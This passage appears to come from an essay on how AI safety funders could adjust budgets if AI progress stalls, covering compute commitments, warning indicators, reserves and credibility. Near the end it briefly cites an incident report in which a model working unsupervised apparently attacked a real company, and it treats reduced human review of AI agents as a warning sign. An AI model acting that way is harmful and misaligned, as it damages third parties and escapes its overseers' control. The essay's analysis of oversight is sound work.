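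According to one account, the safety tax peaks when AI is somewhat more capable than people. Before that, companies can still watch and overpower their systems. Much later, researchers may have well-tested methods and AI that can judge safety questions itself. In between, capability research could advance faster than safety research. The later fall in the tax is speculative, since AI might remain poor at questions whose answers can't be checked. But if the account is right, a plateau just above human level would be especially bad, because AI would stay at the point where the safety tax is highest.

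A company could commit in advance to giving safety a larger share of its compute. In Gan's model, taking this compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Among the rules tested, also taking compute from capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point in either case. Committing before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside in the model, unless the research also advances capability. For a philanthropic funder, helping to design and enforce such commitments is therefore cheaper than buying its own stock of chips.

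### Rules for changing the budget

Coefficient Giving says its head of AI grantmaking was persuaded that powerful AI may come sooner by capability progress, AI agents that write code, revenue growth and everyday use. That is reasonable evidence, but revenue growth could reverse in a bad year for investors even while AI kept improving. Writing down in advance what would change the budget makes it harder for a funder to follow the general mood.

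Capability measures are the obvious indicators, but companies' internal figures could give funders earlier warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its compute. The thresholds below are illustrative.

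| Indicator | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, composite indices, pretraining losses | two or more flat for a year | change the mix of work, keep the total nearly the same |
| The same measures | flat for three years | make fewer new commitments, keep core programmes |
| Share of AI research done by AI | doubles in six months | release reserves for automated safety research |
| Oversight of AI agents | serious new incidents, or fewer actions reviewed | more monitoring and independent testing |
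| Safety's share of research compute | falls while automation rises | pay for outside compute and work on binding commitments |
| Investment in chips and data centres | falls by half | use reserves to protect long programmes |

One year without capability progress should change safety funding only slightly. Outsiders need about a year to recognise a complete stop, and on the earlier estimate even a real one-year stall has only a 5% to 25% chance of lasting ten years. If half of the stalls that last that long would be below the capability level at which AI could cause a catastrophe, there is a 2.5% to 12.5% chance that safety work has lost most of its purpose. Under the earlier budget formula, that justifies cutting the safety budget by 4% to 17%.

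After three flat years, the range for other technologies gives a 10% to 50% chance that the plateau lasts ten years, and the same calculation gives a cut of 7% to 34%. Both ranges are somewhat too high because the formula treats a ten-year plateau as permanent.

Cuts are also hard to reverse. If a laboratory closes, its researchers find other jobs, and a funder can't rehire the team when progress resumes. Grants of two or three years, like those to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, already last longer than it takes to recognise that progress has stopped. A funder could keep these grants and adjust only the renewals.

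Funders can change the mix of work sooner than they change total spending. If progress stalls, it makes sense to spend less on tests for the next generation of models and more on theory, regulators and careful study of the systems already in use. If progress speeds up, quick projects and automated safety research should get more money.

### Safety funding and credibility in an AI winter

An AI winter could reduce safety funding just when the extra time would be most useful, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and many potential donors made their money in technology. The field hopes for more money (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), but Coefficient Giving warns that nobody knows how much will arrive or when. If, for example, half of the $1.85 billion depended on AI wealth and that half fell by 70%, the field would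 lose about $650 million a year. Companies would probably cut their own safety teams at the same time.

A funder can prepare by keeping part of its reserve in assets that don't rise and fall with AI companies, and by setting aside enough to fund long programmes through two or three bad years. Astralis, for example, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from the major AI companies. Small groups kept neural network research going after 1969 with far less money, but a safety field that had shrunk to that size would struggle to use the extra time from a plateau.

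Political support could shrink as well. Leicht expects a loss of credibility, and also expects companies to press governments to remove safety rules to revive innovation. Ord thinks some credibility could be lost as early as 2027, because many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Both advise against making claims that would look foolish after a few quiet years.

The case for some safety work doesn't depend on any forecast. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that models increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. They would keep doing this in an AI winter. A regulator who no longer believed predictions about superintelligence could still ask why a model had attacked a real company.
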